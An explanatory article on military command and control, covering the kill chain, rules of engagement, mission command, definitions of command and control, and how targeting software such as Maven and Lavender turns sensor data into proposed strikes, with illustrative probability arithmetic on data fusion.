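# Human control and machine-speed decisions in military command and control

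## How a military engagement is decided

Command and control is the work of deciding what armed forces will do, telling them, and finding out whether they did it. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines it as the authority and direction that a properly appointed commander exercises over the forces placed under him or her, though theorists disagree about where command ends and control begins. In war, much of this work leads up to engagements. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets.

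Armed forces use software in that work. Some programs pick possible targets out of sensor data and propose them to officers, and some weapons choose what to hit after launch. Parts of the process already run at machine speed, which means that sensing, choosing and acting happen too fast for a person to examine each step before the next. The ordinary procedure is slower and involves more people than outsiders tend to imagine, and looking at it makes it easier to see what people stand to lose at machine speed.

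### From detection to damage assessment

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that by about 2025 armed forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the planet. The phrase became something of an unofficial slogan, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts in *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), and "engage" and "assess" were later added. The six verbs now name the steps of the sequence in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Soldiers also call this sequence the kill chain.

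Suppose a drone comes across an enemy armoured vehicle parked at a school during an operation. The Air Force uses a vehicle in that position as an example when it explains the law. Earlier planning made this find more likely. Commanders have already said which kinds of target matter most and which areas to watch, and the Air Force warns them against sending out sensors with no idea of what they might collect. An analyst sees a vehicle-like shape in the video and nominates it for a closer look, but nobody has yet decided to attack.

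To fix the target, staff turn more sensors on it until they know what it is and exactly where it is. That may mean taking a second drone off another job. Staff in the air operations centre can often make that choice themselves, but sometimes the air component commander, who runs the air side of the campaign, has to make it. Staff ask whether the vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type it is, then (if they can tell) what it intends. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed, which determines how much time they have for the remaining steps. Tracking means keeping sensors on the vehicle. If they lose it behind a building, they may have to fix it again, or even find it again.

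Most of the decisions are made in the "target" step, which the Air Force says can take the longest. Staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it, and estimate the damage to civilians and their property. They check the target against the no-strike list, which holds protected places such as hospitals, and a list of lawful targets that carry special restrictions. Then a person with engagement authority, the power to approve an attack, decides whether to approve this one. In the "engage" step, staff confirm again that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it.

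Assessment is by far the slowest part. A first estimate of physical damage typically takes an hour or two after imagery or a crew's account comes in, and formal reporting normally follows a day later. Judging the strike's effect on a whole enemy system, such as an air-defence network, takes weeks to months. A commander who cannot wait may accept a prediction based on the weapon's known accuracy and reliability. A force can therefore attack much faster without learning any sooner whether it hit the right target.

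### Rules of engagement and legal review

Rules of engagement are directives that set out when forces may fight and within what limits. They combine national policy, mission needs and the law. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), a commander's targeting guidance may be stricter than the law of armed conflict but never looser. The rules apply early, because they help determine how certain an identification must be, and again at approval.

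NATO also wants legal advisers involved from the beginning of the targeting process, reviewing targets and asking for more intelligence where they need it. The commander remains responsible for the decision. NATO insists on formal records of both the decisions and the legal advice.

For the vehicle at the school, two legal principles matter most. Distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, and an armoured vehicle in combat use is one. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The expected harm depends on who is in the school, the weapon and the time of day, so an analyst may reduce it by proposing a smaller bomb or a strike at night. The alliance uses an American method to estimate this harm and describes it as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement. A program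 can estimate casualties, but a person has to judge whether they are excessive, and the law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Even after approval, the people carrying out the attack should cancel or suspend it if the target turns out not to be military or the likely harm to be excessive.

Allies disagree about how to treat an object when it is unclear whether it is a military target. Under NATO's text, staff should presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house, is not contributing to military action. The United States recorded a reservation, stating that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might require more certainty than combat allows. Two officers in the same headquarters could therefore start from different assumptions about the same ambiguous building.

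### Days, minutes, seconds

The sequence above can take days or minutes, but there is hardly time for it when a weapon is already in flight towards the defender.

Planned strikes, which doctrine calls deliberate targeting, allow the most time for decisions. Air planning cycles take roughly 72 to 96 hours, and the U.S. Air Force usually has five daily tasking orders in progress at once, from one whose results staff are still assessing to one for which they are still setting objectives. Senior leaders make their decisions well before takeoff, and the joint force commander approves the planned missions. Engagement authority then passes down, normally to the weapon's operator, who works within written instructions.

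Dynamic strikes are attacks on targets that turn up too late for the plan, such as the vehicle at the school, and staff may have to complete them in minutes. A fixed target can also become dynamic, for example if enemy troops reach a bridge on tomorrow's list a day early. The Air Force uses the same steps as for planned strikes but has staff do them in parallel. It wants the command post with the best picture of the situation and a direct line to the weapon to have the authority to engage. In practice, the chief of the operations shift may approve the strike, or, for politically sensitive targets, someone above the theatre commander may do so.

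The Air Force lists several risks of attacking in haste. Staff have less time to coordinate, which increases the danger to friendly troops and civilians. The nearest available aircraft may carry the wrong munition, and nobody may have thought carefully about fuse settings or the direction of attack. Commanders are supposed to weigh these risks against the consequences of letting the target go.

Defence against incoming weapons happens in seconds. A missile that flies at 600 metres a second and first shows on radar 20 kilometres away arrives in 33 seconds, and the defender's last useful chance to fire comes before that. The time from detection to that last chance is the decision window, and here it is too short for a target list or validation board. NATO states that its targeting procedures do not limit self-defence, and it has a separate term, combat engagement, for attacks outside self-defence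 that are too immediate for either deliberate or dynamic targeting. The law of armed conflict still applies in self-defence, as Belgium pointed out in a reservation against a NATO diagram. Because the window is so short, people have to make much of the decision earlier, when they settle what counts as a threat and when they switch the defences to automatic.

### The loop, and who goes round it

Officers often describe all of this with the OODA loop, named for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, introduced it, and the U.S. Marine Corps starts its account of command from it in *Command and Control Theory*. A tank commander sees a flash on a ridge, takes it for an anti-tank team, decides to back behind a barn, does so, and looks again. The kill chain roughly fits the loop, since finding, fixing and tracking are mostly observing and orienting, and assessment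 is observing again. The Marine Corps also claims that whoever completes the loop faster than the enemy gains an advantage that grows with each cycle, though critics dispute this. It adds that the aim is meaningful action, not merely speed.

A large force contains many such loops running at different speeds. If every observation had to go up to one general and every order had to come back down, the whole force could act only as fast as the general could make decisions. The Marine Corps calls this detailed command and control, and considers it slow to react and easy to disrupt.

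The alternative is mission command, in which commanders state their intent and the limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The U.S. Army traces it to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena, and says it is needed because no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important choice in a battle. For example, a lieutenant may be ordered to take the north road to a hill in order to close the valley behind it. If the north road turns out to be mined, the lieutenant can take the south road without asking.

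That works only if the lieutenant knows what the hill was for. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, its method in outline (the Army speaks of key tasks), and the situation it should end in. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and push as far as he could into enemy country. Grant asked to see Sherman's plan but left him "free to execute it in your own way". Sherman replied six days after the date of Grant's letter, restating the aim in his own words and adding that Johnston must never have troops to spare against Grant. His reply is fairly good evidence that he had understood the intent.

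Under mission command, the freedom subordinates get varies with the situation. The Army advises tighter control where many units must closely coordinate their timing, as in an air assault, and lists legal and ethical ambiguity among the factors a commander should consider. It also holds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, a distinction that matters a good deal when some subordinates are machines.

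Discussions of automation usually sort engagements by where a person stands relative to the loop. With a person in the loop, someone must approve each engagement, as when a drone crew waits for an officer's clearance before releasing a missile. With a person on the loop, someone watches and can stop the system, as when sailors let an air-defence gun fire by itself but keep a hand near the off switch. With a person out of the loop, no one can intervene in time, as with an anti-radar missile that picks its target after launch and takes no further orders. These categories do not describe how much the person knows about the target. The officer who clears the drone crew may have studied the target for a week, or may have only a labelled dot on a screen.

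### Software that advises and weapons that choose

A decision support system is software that assembles information, nominates targets or proposes plans for a person to act on. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. In principle, the difference is simply whether a person or the system acts on the output.

Decision support has existed since the 1970s, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"*, and early systems used intricate decision trees to which specialists gradually added their knowledge. Machine learning replaced much of this manual work with training on large amounts of data, so that a system can learn to recognise a tank in live video or sift intercepted calls and social-media posts. Vendors also advertise language models for writing briefings and draft reports, and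 Palantir, an American software company, says that users of its data platform MetaConstellation can ask it questions in plain English. Weapons that select their own targets have also existed for decades. Examples include the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy, both of which attack radars.

The line between the categories blurs when a weapon loses its link to its operator. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, sells a module that lets a drone complete an attack after jamming has cut off the operator. Until then, a person is flying the drone and may already have chosen the target, so how much is left for the machine to select depends on when the link is lost.

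Two Israeli systems that count as decision support under the definitions above blur the distinction more seriously. According to reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, Lavender scores people on factors such as their phone contacts, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, and ranks them by how likely they are to pose a threat. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Israel says that a human operator must always approve a lethal or destructive action, and has likened its software to a glorified Excel sheet.

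If an officer approves every name on a target list produced by software, and checks nothing that the software had not already checked, the same people would die without the officer's involvement. The software has then selected the targets, just as it would in an autonomous weapon. The officer could still have refused, and can be questioned afterwards. How much this matters depends on whether the officer had the time and information to refuse, and ever did. Knowing which category the software belongs to is not enough to determine any of this.

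Wood and colleagues have a related worry about these systems. Software that nominates targets lets people offload the moral choice of who might live or die. Even when people keep the whole decision, the way the screen presents a recommendation can incline them to accept it. Wood and colleagues think autonomous weapons are less prone to this particular problem, presumably because whoever launches one knows they have made a decision.

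This raises three questions. Can command be separated from control, so that an officer directs a force without deciding its individual engagements? Can people still control engagements when they have only seconds to decide, or when proposals arrive faster than anyone can check them? And who is accountable for the result when software found the target, one officer approved it and another had set the limits months earlier?

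## What separates command from control

Whether an officer can command a force without controlling its individual engagements depends partly on what "command" and "control" mean, and armed forces have never quite agreed on that. In 1993 two Canadian defence scientists, Pigeau and McCann, began a year of studying the question through reading, interviews with commanders and military conferences. *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002) reports that they found little consensus among soldiers or researchers. NATO's definition of command contained the word "control", and its definition of control borrowed from its definition of command. Pigeau and McCann set aside the official definitions and wrote their own.

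### Five definitions

The oldest of the official texts is the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996), and a 2018 revision changed only its gendered wording. The U.S. Army, by contrast, replaced the term "command and control" with "mission command" in 2012, and used the new term for a staff function, a system and a philosophy all at once. It brought the old term back in 2019 because its leaders had come to expect different things from "mission command".

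The Australian Defence Force rewrote its doctrine, *Command*, in January 2024. The new version no longer treats mission command as the single right approach, but as part of a spectrum that includes more prescriptive ways of commanding. It also covers accountability in more detail, after an inquiry into Afghanistan found the earlier doctrine lacking. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the new doctrine's definition of control. For US joint doctrine, which covers all the American services, the table uses the wording McGiffin quoted in *Mission (Command) Complete* (2024).

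| Source | Command | Control |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army, 2019 | Legal authority over subordinates that comes with rank or assignment | Regulating forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends |
| US joint doctrine, as McGiffin quotes it | Motivating and directing people and organisations into action | Managing and directing forces within the commander's authority; "inherent in command" |
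| U.S. Marine Corps, 1996 | Exercising authority: deciding what needs doing and directing others | Feedback about the effects of the action |
| Australian Defence Force, 2024 | The same legal authority as in the U.S. Army's definition | Authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, with responsibility for implementing orders |
| Pigeau and McCann, 2002 | "The creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission" | The structures and processes that command devises to enable itself and manage risk |

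Technology has changed some of these definitions surprisingly little. Australia's definition of control is almost word for word the one NATO was using in 1988, which Curts and Campbell reprint in *Rethinking Command & Control* (2006).

The bigger difference is between the official texts and Pigeau and McCann. Under the Army's definition, an appointment order shows who is in command. Pigeau and McCann define command by what a person does, so rank is neither necessary nor sufficient. By their definition, a soldier cut off from the unit can command with nobody to give orders to, while a general appointed to command is not commanding if he or she merely follows procedure.

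### Three meanings of control

Most of the confusion in debates about machines comes from the word "control". In the Army's usage, it means regulating forces by giving units their tasks and boundaries, setting procedures, and checking that the operation is going as intended.

Engineers use "control" in a narrower sense, to mean feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. Pigeau and McCann treat feedback as one part of military control, along with rules of engagement, military law and the chain of command. The Marine Corps bases its whole definition of control on feedback, but with a commander at the centre, who uses reports about the enemy, neighbouring units and the commander's own troops to judge how far the situation is from the goal, and then adjusts.

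People who debate autonomous weapons usually use "control" to mean human control of an engagement, which is a person's ability to understand, decide on and stop a particular use of force.

A ship's captain who switches an air-defence gun to automatic may have regulated it closely, giving it a sector to cover and a rule about what it may shoot at. The gun also gets excellent feedback, because its radar continuously corrects its aim. But if it targets a friendly helicopter, nobody may have time to stop it, and human control of that engagement is missing. By contrast, a soldier cut off from his unit has full control over each shot, but no headquarters regulates what he does or hears about the result.

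This matters when somebody proposes to let machines do the controlling. The U.S. Marine Corps wrote in 1996 that some command and control has to happen so quickly that only computers can do it, and gave guiding a missile in flight as its example. Hardly anyone objects to that. Hepworth and colleagues make a more ambitious claim, that the human role moves from control to command as robots become more autonomous. That may well be true of regulating forces, but it does not follow that people can do without the ability to stop a particular attack.

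The Marine Corps also doubts that commanders ever had the kind of control the word suggests. A pilot controls an aircraft, but a flight leader does not directly control the other pilots' aircraft, and no commander controls the weather or the enemy. The Marine Corps calls precise control in war a delusion, and compares good command to a basketball team cooperating rather than a chess player moving pieces. Critics who say automation will take control away from commanders should therefore specify which kind of control they mean, because commanders may never have had that kind.

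### The rifle and the relayed order

Pigeau and McCann sort military acts into commanding and controlling. Commanding includes creating new structures and procedures, setting the conditions for starting and ending them, starting and ending them, and changing them when the situation demands it. Controlling means monitoring what is already running, carrying out set procedures, and adjusting them in ways the plan provides for.

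At an air-defence battery, for example, the officer who writes the rule for switching to automatic fire is exercising command, and so is the officer who suspends it because an airliner has strayed into the area. A crew member who watches the radar display, works through the start-up list and raises the alert level at the hour given in the plan is exercising control. Pigeau and McCann think following a procedure is often best, since reinventing an existing solution would waste time.

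They illustrate the difference with a person firing a rifle. The first step is deciding when to pull the trigger, which means asking whether the conditions are right, whether it is safe, and whether one is ready to accept responsibility for hitting or missing. This is commanding. Watching where the shots land and correcting the aim is controlling. If a second person says exactly when to start and stop shooting, that person commands and the person with the rifle controls.

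In the other example, a platoon commander receives an order from the company commander and passes it to a sergeant unchanged. Pigeau and McCann say the platoon commander is controlling, even though he has given an order. He would be commanding only if he had interpreted the order and altered it to suit the situation.

Software could take the company commander's place. A decision support system proposes a strike on the armoured vehicle at the school, and an officer sends the proposal on unaltered. Like the platoon commander in the relay example, the officer is controlling. But the platoon commander's order came from somebody above him who was commanding, while this proposal came from software, and Pigeau and McCann do not accept that software can command. Either nobody commanded this attack, or people commanded it earlier, when they decided what the software should look for and when its proposals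 should go forward. Pigeau and McCann would presumably choose the second answer, since they count setting the conditions for action as commanding.

Pigeau and McCann's treatment of relayed orders is probably too strict. Suppose the officer asks the rifleman's questions about the proposed strike, finds that the conditions are right, accepts responsibility, and sends the proposal on unchanged. That looks a lot like deciding to pull the trigger. It would be odd if moving the aim point by ten metres were enough to turn a relay into an act of command. Altering a proposal is good evidence that somebody thought about it, but the thinking and the readiness to refuse seem to be what matters.

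Under the Army's definition, an officer with engagement authority who approves every proposal without scrutiny is still in command and still answers for the results. This legal definition therefore helps establish who is responsible, but not whether that person did anything. Pigeau and McCann's definition helps establish the second but not the first.

### Human command, machine control

If commanding and controlling are different activities, dividing them between people and machines is an appealing idea. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) has a section headed "Human Command and Machine Control". The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American research institute, published the study, and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, sponsored it.

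They say the United States relies on fairly small numbers of expensive, multi-purpose ships, aircraft and large formations, which an enemy can detect and which need a lot of protection. They want many smaller crewed and uncrewed units that a commander can combine and recombine. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, compares the units to the tiles of a mosaic. The aim is to disrupt an opponent's decisions by presenting it with several problems at once, rather than to destroy its forces until it cannot fight.

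A staff could not easily run such a force by hand. Clark and colleagues complain that theatre-wide headquarters can already decide only as fast as their staff can plan, and that the range of situations at that level makes automated aids hard to use. They also expect the enemy to interfere with long-distance communications. Slides published in 2021 by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, propose that machine control should let the command structure change with the communications available. A 2021 symposium paper published by the Japanese defence research institute NIDS argues that the side able to carry out the larger and more varied set of actions would have an "optionality advantage". The software therefore searches through the possible combinations and organises the units, while a person sets their purpose.

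The wording varies. One Hudson Institute account describes units under human command with "AI-enabled machine control", while an invitation to a Hudson Institute event on the same ideas uses "machine-assisted control". The second phrase could describe an officer who controls units with the help of software, but the first suggests that the software controls them.

Pigeau and McCann's definitions do not really support this division of labour. Pigeau and McCann count creating new structures as part of command, which they reserve for people. Software does this if it assembles a combination of drones, jammers and launchers that nobody had planned, for a task that came up an hour ago. The division makes more sense with the Army's definitions, under which a person keeps the legal authority and software helps regulate the forces. Even then, the Army makes the commander responsible for deciding how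 much control a situation needs, so a person would have to decide how far the software may go.

The slogan also leaves unclear whether anyone can stop a given attack. "Machine control" would describe both software that finds the nearest suitable launcher and waits for an officer and software that finds the launcher and fires it.

### Do only humans command?

Pigeau and McCann call it a fundamental assumption that only humans command. The U.S. Army similarly writes that command depends on actions only human beings can perform, and the Australian Defence Force repeats this, adding "despite the advance of technology".

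Taken one way, the assumption is true by definition. If command is an expression of human will, then software that did everything a general does, and did it better, still would not be commanding. This reading does not help an armed force decide which tasks it can safely hand over. But Pigeau and McCann also support the assumption with empirical claims. They say that only humans are inventive enough to solve complicated and unexpected problems, have the drive to turn a satisfactory performance into an outstanding one, and accept responsibility for success or failure.

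The claim about inventiveness is much weaker now than it was in 2002. Pigeau and McCann deliberately set a low standard for creativity because they want to say that every soldier is capable of command. Their examples of ordinary creativity include negotiating a way through checkpoints and planning an alternative route home from work. Phones now routinely plan alternative routes. Pigeau and McCann also wrote that plans do not change of their own accord, but navigation software now changes them whenever it detects a traffic jam. Armed forces have experimented with software that devises whole courses of action.

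Most people would credit an officer with a plan even though instructors and doctrine writers shaped the officer's thinking. By the same reasoning, the creativity in a program's plan need not belong to the people who wrote the software and gave it its goals. It is still fair to ask how good a program's plans are when an enemy is trying to mislead it, but that question is about performance, and the answer can change from one year to the next.

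Will is harder to assess. Pigeau and McCann use the term to mean reaching a decision of one's own and being determined to act on it despite opposition. Their example of its absence is a work-to-rule, in which employees do exactly what their instructions require and production slows sharply. The employees are as capable as before, but they have withdrawn their good will, and the rules never covered all the small problems that come up.

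Software can persist in an attack, as an anti-radar missile does, but the missile did not decide that the radar mattered and cannot judge when it has stopped mattering. A commander does not have to settle the partly philosophical question of whether some future system could reach a decision of its own, but does need to know whether the system will detect when an attack no longer serves its purpose.

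For Pigeau and McCann, responsibility depends on acceptance, not performance. A superior can list what a subordinate will answer for, but the subordinate is not responsible until they accept it. Command is in balance when a person has authority and accepts a matching responsibility. Because Pigeau and McCann regard automated systems as incapable of accepting responsibility, they warn of "dangerous command", which is authority without responsibility. They call responsibility without enough authority "ineffectual command". Their example is General Dallaire in Rwanda, who felt deeply responsible for his peacekeeping mission but lacked the power to carry it out.

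They argue that giving an automated system the power to act quickly risks producing both conditions at once. The system has authority but cannot accept responsibility for it. The human commander is still expected to answer for what the system does, while having less say over it.

"Only humans command" is therefore most defensible as a claim about who can answer for an attack. On this reading, an officer may take a plan from software, much as officers have always taken plans from their staffs, but may not hand over the authority to command.

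### Command in name only

A critic can accept all of this and still think that command and control are inseparable. To direct a force, a commander needs an appointment and some way to find out what the force is doing and to change it. If software acts too fast for the commander to do either, the commander still holds the post and takes the blame but no longer directs the force.

Military writers mostly agree with the critic that command requires control. The U.S. Army states that effective command is impossible without control. Pigeau and McCann agree that nobody can exercise command without it, though they insist that control should always be subordinate to command. Friedman and Garard (2020) argue in *Clarifying Command* that most of the U.S. military should think of the whole activity as "command and feedback".

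Two failures that Curts and Campbell describe show that even when it is clear who is in command, authority is of little use if the systems for producing and delivering orders break down. In June 1967, during the fighting between Israel and Egypt, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the reconnaissance ship USS Liberty to move farther from the coast. They sent five high-priority messages, and none arrived for more than 13 hours. By then Israeli aircraft and patrol boats had attacked the ship, apparently by mistake, and killed 34 Americans. In 1996, during an exercise, an expired software licence shut down the system that a US commander needed to produce and send out the orders for an air operation.

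Defenders of delegation can reply that commanders have always directed people they could neither see nor stop. In 1778 the American commissioners sent out the naval captain John Paul Jones with orders to harass the enemy in whatever way he thought best. Jones himself chose to raid the English harbour of Whitehaven, according to Friedman and Garard. When the candles his crew had brought to burn the ships went out, they looked for another flame and found some tar. The commissioners could not have planned or supervised the raid, but they had set its purpose.

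The U.S. Marine Corps opens its doctrine with a short story in which an unexpected enemy column wrecks a general's plan. By the end of the day, the general is exhausted and declines to read the new order before it goes out. He says his chief of staff knows his intent, and she initials the order for him. The story presents this as a system working well.

These cases show that a commander need not supervise every engagement, but they are a weaker defence of leaving engagements to software. Jones could have called off the raid on Whitehaven at the last moment, when the commissioners no longer could. By delegating to him, they moved human control of the engagement to him, whereas delegating to an autonomous weapon may leave nobody in control.

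Jones also knew the purpose of his raid, as mission command requires. The Army expects subordinates who depart from their orders to report it as soon as they can. Hepworth and colleagues, who favour human command over human control as the standard for military machines, consider whether machines can meet the principles of mission command. For several principles, they answer "yes and no", depending on the context.

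Friedman and Garard borrow a distinction between three ways of commanding from the military historian Martin van Creveld. Some commanders direct the action in person on the battlefield. Others command by planning, which means writing orders beforehand and relying on people to follow them. Others command by influence, which means choosing and training subordinates and trusting them to act on their own. Mission command relies heavily on influence. An officer who releases a weapon with preset rules is commanding by planning, though he may feel that he is commanding by influence. He therefore faces the usual weakness of plans, which cope badly with whatever the planner did not foresee.

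How much feedback a commander needs seems to depend on what he or she is still deciding. A commander who no longer decides on individual attacks can do without a report before each one, but if the software is hitting the wrong things, the commander has to find out early enough to prevent further attacks. This could be difficult at machine speed. The first damage estimate usually comes an hour or two after a strike, so a system that started one attack a minute could repeat the same mistake sixty times before the commander heard of it. Command is possible without control of each engagement, but it requires either feedback that keeps up with the attacks or a limit on how many attacks the system may make before a person looks at the results.

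### Four commanders over one firefight

Technology can also tempt commanders to make decisions they should leave to others. Pigeau and McCann quote van Creveld's description of the Vietnam War, in which a company commander fought on the ground while his battalion commander watched from a helicopter overhead. The brigade commander circled about a thousand feet above that, and the division commander was higher still. Three senior officers managed one company's fight because helicopters and radios had made it possible.

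The Marine Corps' story includes a computerised version. A battalion commander follows his platoons on a screen, zooms in, and orders one of them to turn up a small valley that looks like an ideal route. The lieutenant on the spot finds it choked with thorn bushes, and her Marines have already seen a better approach less than 200 yards ahead. She curses the tracking device, then decides that the problem is how her superiors are using it, not the device itself.

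Neither example shows how common this behaviour is, and the Marine Corps invented its example, but there is a plausible reason to expect more of it. McGiffin points out that armed forces delegated decisions largely because headquarters were too far from the fighting to make them in time. As networks and software shorten the delay, that reason for delegating weakens, and McGiffin concludes that mission command will need to change. Clark and colleagues expect nearly the opposite, because they think an enemy will disrupt the networks and make centralised decisions impossible. Which of them is right depends on how well communications hold up in a major war, which may vary by day and place.

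Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian field marshal, objected to constant intervention for a reason that applies even if the network works perfectly. In the passage that Friedman and Garard quote, he warns that a commander who keeps stepping in takes over others' work and adds to his own tasks until he can no longer do them all. A better network would let a general look in on every platoon, but the general's attention would still be limited, and software that proposes more engagements would use it up sooner.

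## How sensor data become a target on a commander's screen

By the time a possible target appears on a commander's screen, software and staff have discarded almost everything the sensors recorded, because there is too much for people to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS adds that American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone watching the footage.

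Data fusion combines reports from several sensors and sources into one estimate of what is where. It produces the common operational picture, the shared display of friendly, enemy and civilian positions from which a headquarters works. Each of the several steps in this process loses some information, and someone had to choose how much each would lose.

### From pixels to a proposed strike

Suppose an enemy has hidden mobile missile launchers among the ordinary lorries in a valley, and a drone and a satellite are both watching.

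The first step is detection. Engineers have trained a computer-vision program on labelled images, and the program scores small patches of each new picture for how much they look like a launcher. It draws a box where the score passes a threshold, and nobody may ever look at the other patches. Defense Daily's *Images from Space for Maven Depend on Analysis of Tiny Field* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), has stressed how much depends on these small patches.

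Suppose 100 of 1,000 vehicles in the valley are launchers. With a low threshold, the program might flag 90 launchers and 90 lorries. With a higher one, it might flag 60 launchers and 18 lorries. At the higher threshold, about three in four boxes are right instead of half, but 40 launchers go undetected instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on whether the commander is more worried about missing a launcher or about bombing a lorry. A commander should make that choice, but an engineer may already have made it by setting the default.

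Detectors can be useful even when they are often wrong. In early trials of Maven, the Pentagon software discussed below, more than half the detections were wrong, according to the online national security publication Lawfare. During one live raid, however, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen.

The software next decides which reports concern the same object, a step called association. Suppose the drone reports a vehicle at 10:00, and two minutes later the satellite reports one 40 metres away. The software compares that gap with the sensors' usual location errors and the distance a vehicle could have driven in that time, and merges the reports if the gap is small enough. Setting the limit too high can merge neighbouring vehicles into one, and setting it too low can make one vehicle appear as two. C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College explains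 in *Fighting with Data* (2026) that modern systems create a data object for each person, place or thing and collect everything known about it there. Once two reports are stored in the same data object, a user may no longer notice that they disagreed about the position.

Tracking links detections of the same vehicle over time. The software predicts where the vehicle should be next and looks for a detection nearby. If the vehicle drives under trees, the software can keep the track for a length of time that someone has chosen, in case the vehicle comes out again. If that time is too long, a different vehicle may come out of the trees and the software may give it the first one's identity.

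To identify the vehicle, the software or an analyst adds other evidence, such as radio signals or the vehicles travelling with it. The resulting label, such as "probable launcher", usually omits the next most likely possibility, such as a crane lorry. In Maven, users can check and correct the labels the software proposes.

The display leaves out more of the data. In demonstrations of Maven, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, 2026). Planners can choose which datasets to see (Breaking Defense, *AI 'unchained'*, 2025). Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes how the system can also restrict data by a user's role or security clearance. These are sensible ways to protect secrets and avoid clutter, but they mean that two officers looking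 at the common operational picture may see different data.

Nomination puts the vehicle forward as a target. Staff or software remove objects that are not lawful targets and rank the rest by the commander's priorities. Ranking does not determine how many targets to keep, so someone has to set a cutoff, whether the list contains launchers or, as with Israel's Lavender, people.

Finally, the software pairs the target with a weapon. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user picks a detected target, compares nearby aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel, and can then order the strike from the same screen. Maven can also show where civilians are, but a ranking by time and fuel would not reflect how much harm each weapon might do to them. A list of weapons would also leave out other options, such as waiting an hour or sending a patrol to look.

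### When 90% should be 50%

Combining reports makes the estimate more reliable if the reports are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a vehicle in the valley is a launcher before any sensor reports on it, so the odds are 1 to 9. The first report is nine times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is not. It multiplies the odds by nine, which makes them even, or 50%. A second, independent report of the same strength multiplies them by nine again, to 9 to 1, or 90%.

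Of 1,000 vehicles like this one, 100 are launchers and 900 are lorries. A sensor that flags 90% of launchers and 10% of lorries will flag 90 of each. A second sensor with the same error rates, applied only to those 180 vehicles, will flag 81 of the launchers and 9 of the lorries. Nine in ten of the vehicles flagged by both sensors are therefore launchers.

Suppose the second report only repeats the first, perhaps because an allied headquarters saw the drone's detection and passed it on as its own. The repeat flags the same 90 launchers and the same 90 lorries, so the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is still 50%. Software that treats every message as new evidence will show 90% whether the second report is independent or a repeat.

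Engineers can avoid double-counting copied messages by tagging each report with its origin and counting each origin once. Tags help less when two separate sensors share a weakness. A long load under a tarpaulin might look like a launcher to both the drone and the satellite. If the second sensor also misidentifies half the lorries that the first misidentified, 81 launchers and 45 lorries remain, and the probability that any one of them is a launcher is about 64%. An enemy can try to cause such shared errors with decoys. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that highly networked command systems may also be more vulnerable to spoofing and manipulated data.

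Association errors do similar damage. If, given all the evidence, there is a one-in-five chance that the second report was about a neighbouring vehicle, the probability falls from 90% to 82%. If the software is known to have merged two different vehicles, the probability returns to 50%. The opposite mistake, splitting one vehicle in two, would show the commander two possible launchers where there is at most one.

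The starting figure can be wrong as well. The 10% might rest on a database entry that places a missile unit in the valley. If the unit left years ago and the true chance is 1%, two independent reports raise it only to 45%. The screen would still show 90%, and inspecting the sensors would not reveal the mistake, because they worked correctly.

These numbers are made up and do not measure how often fielded systems go wrong. Probasco left out the details of how Maven works because the US military is still using it, so outsiders have little information about it. But the arithmetic shows that a percentage on a screen is hard to interpret unless the officer knows where the reports came from and how old the background data are.

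### Maven and its figures

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The name now covers several things, including NGA Maven, an imagery-analysis tool, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's wider platform. The Maven Smart System combines imagery with other intelligence, reports on friendly units and social-media posts, and users choose targets and weapons on it. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting CSIS uses.

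Accounts of how many people use Maven often confuse NGA Maven with the Maven Smart System. In May 2025 Whitworth gave a figure of 20,000 active users, and Breaking Defense quotes him as talking about NGA Maven. CSIS gives the same figure for the Maven Smart System and, using Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months, infers that it had roughly 80,000 by the time of writing. The Pentagon's own count is better evidence. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the system had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

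Many Maven users may never choose a target. The U.S. Marine Corps, for example, has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August 2026 training meeting. In October, the Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

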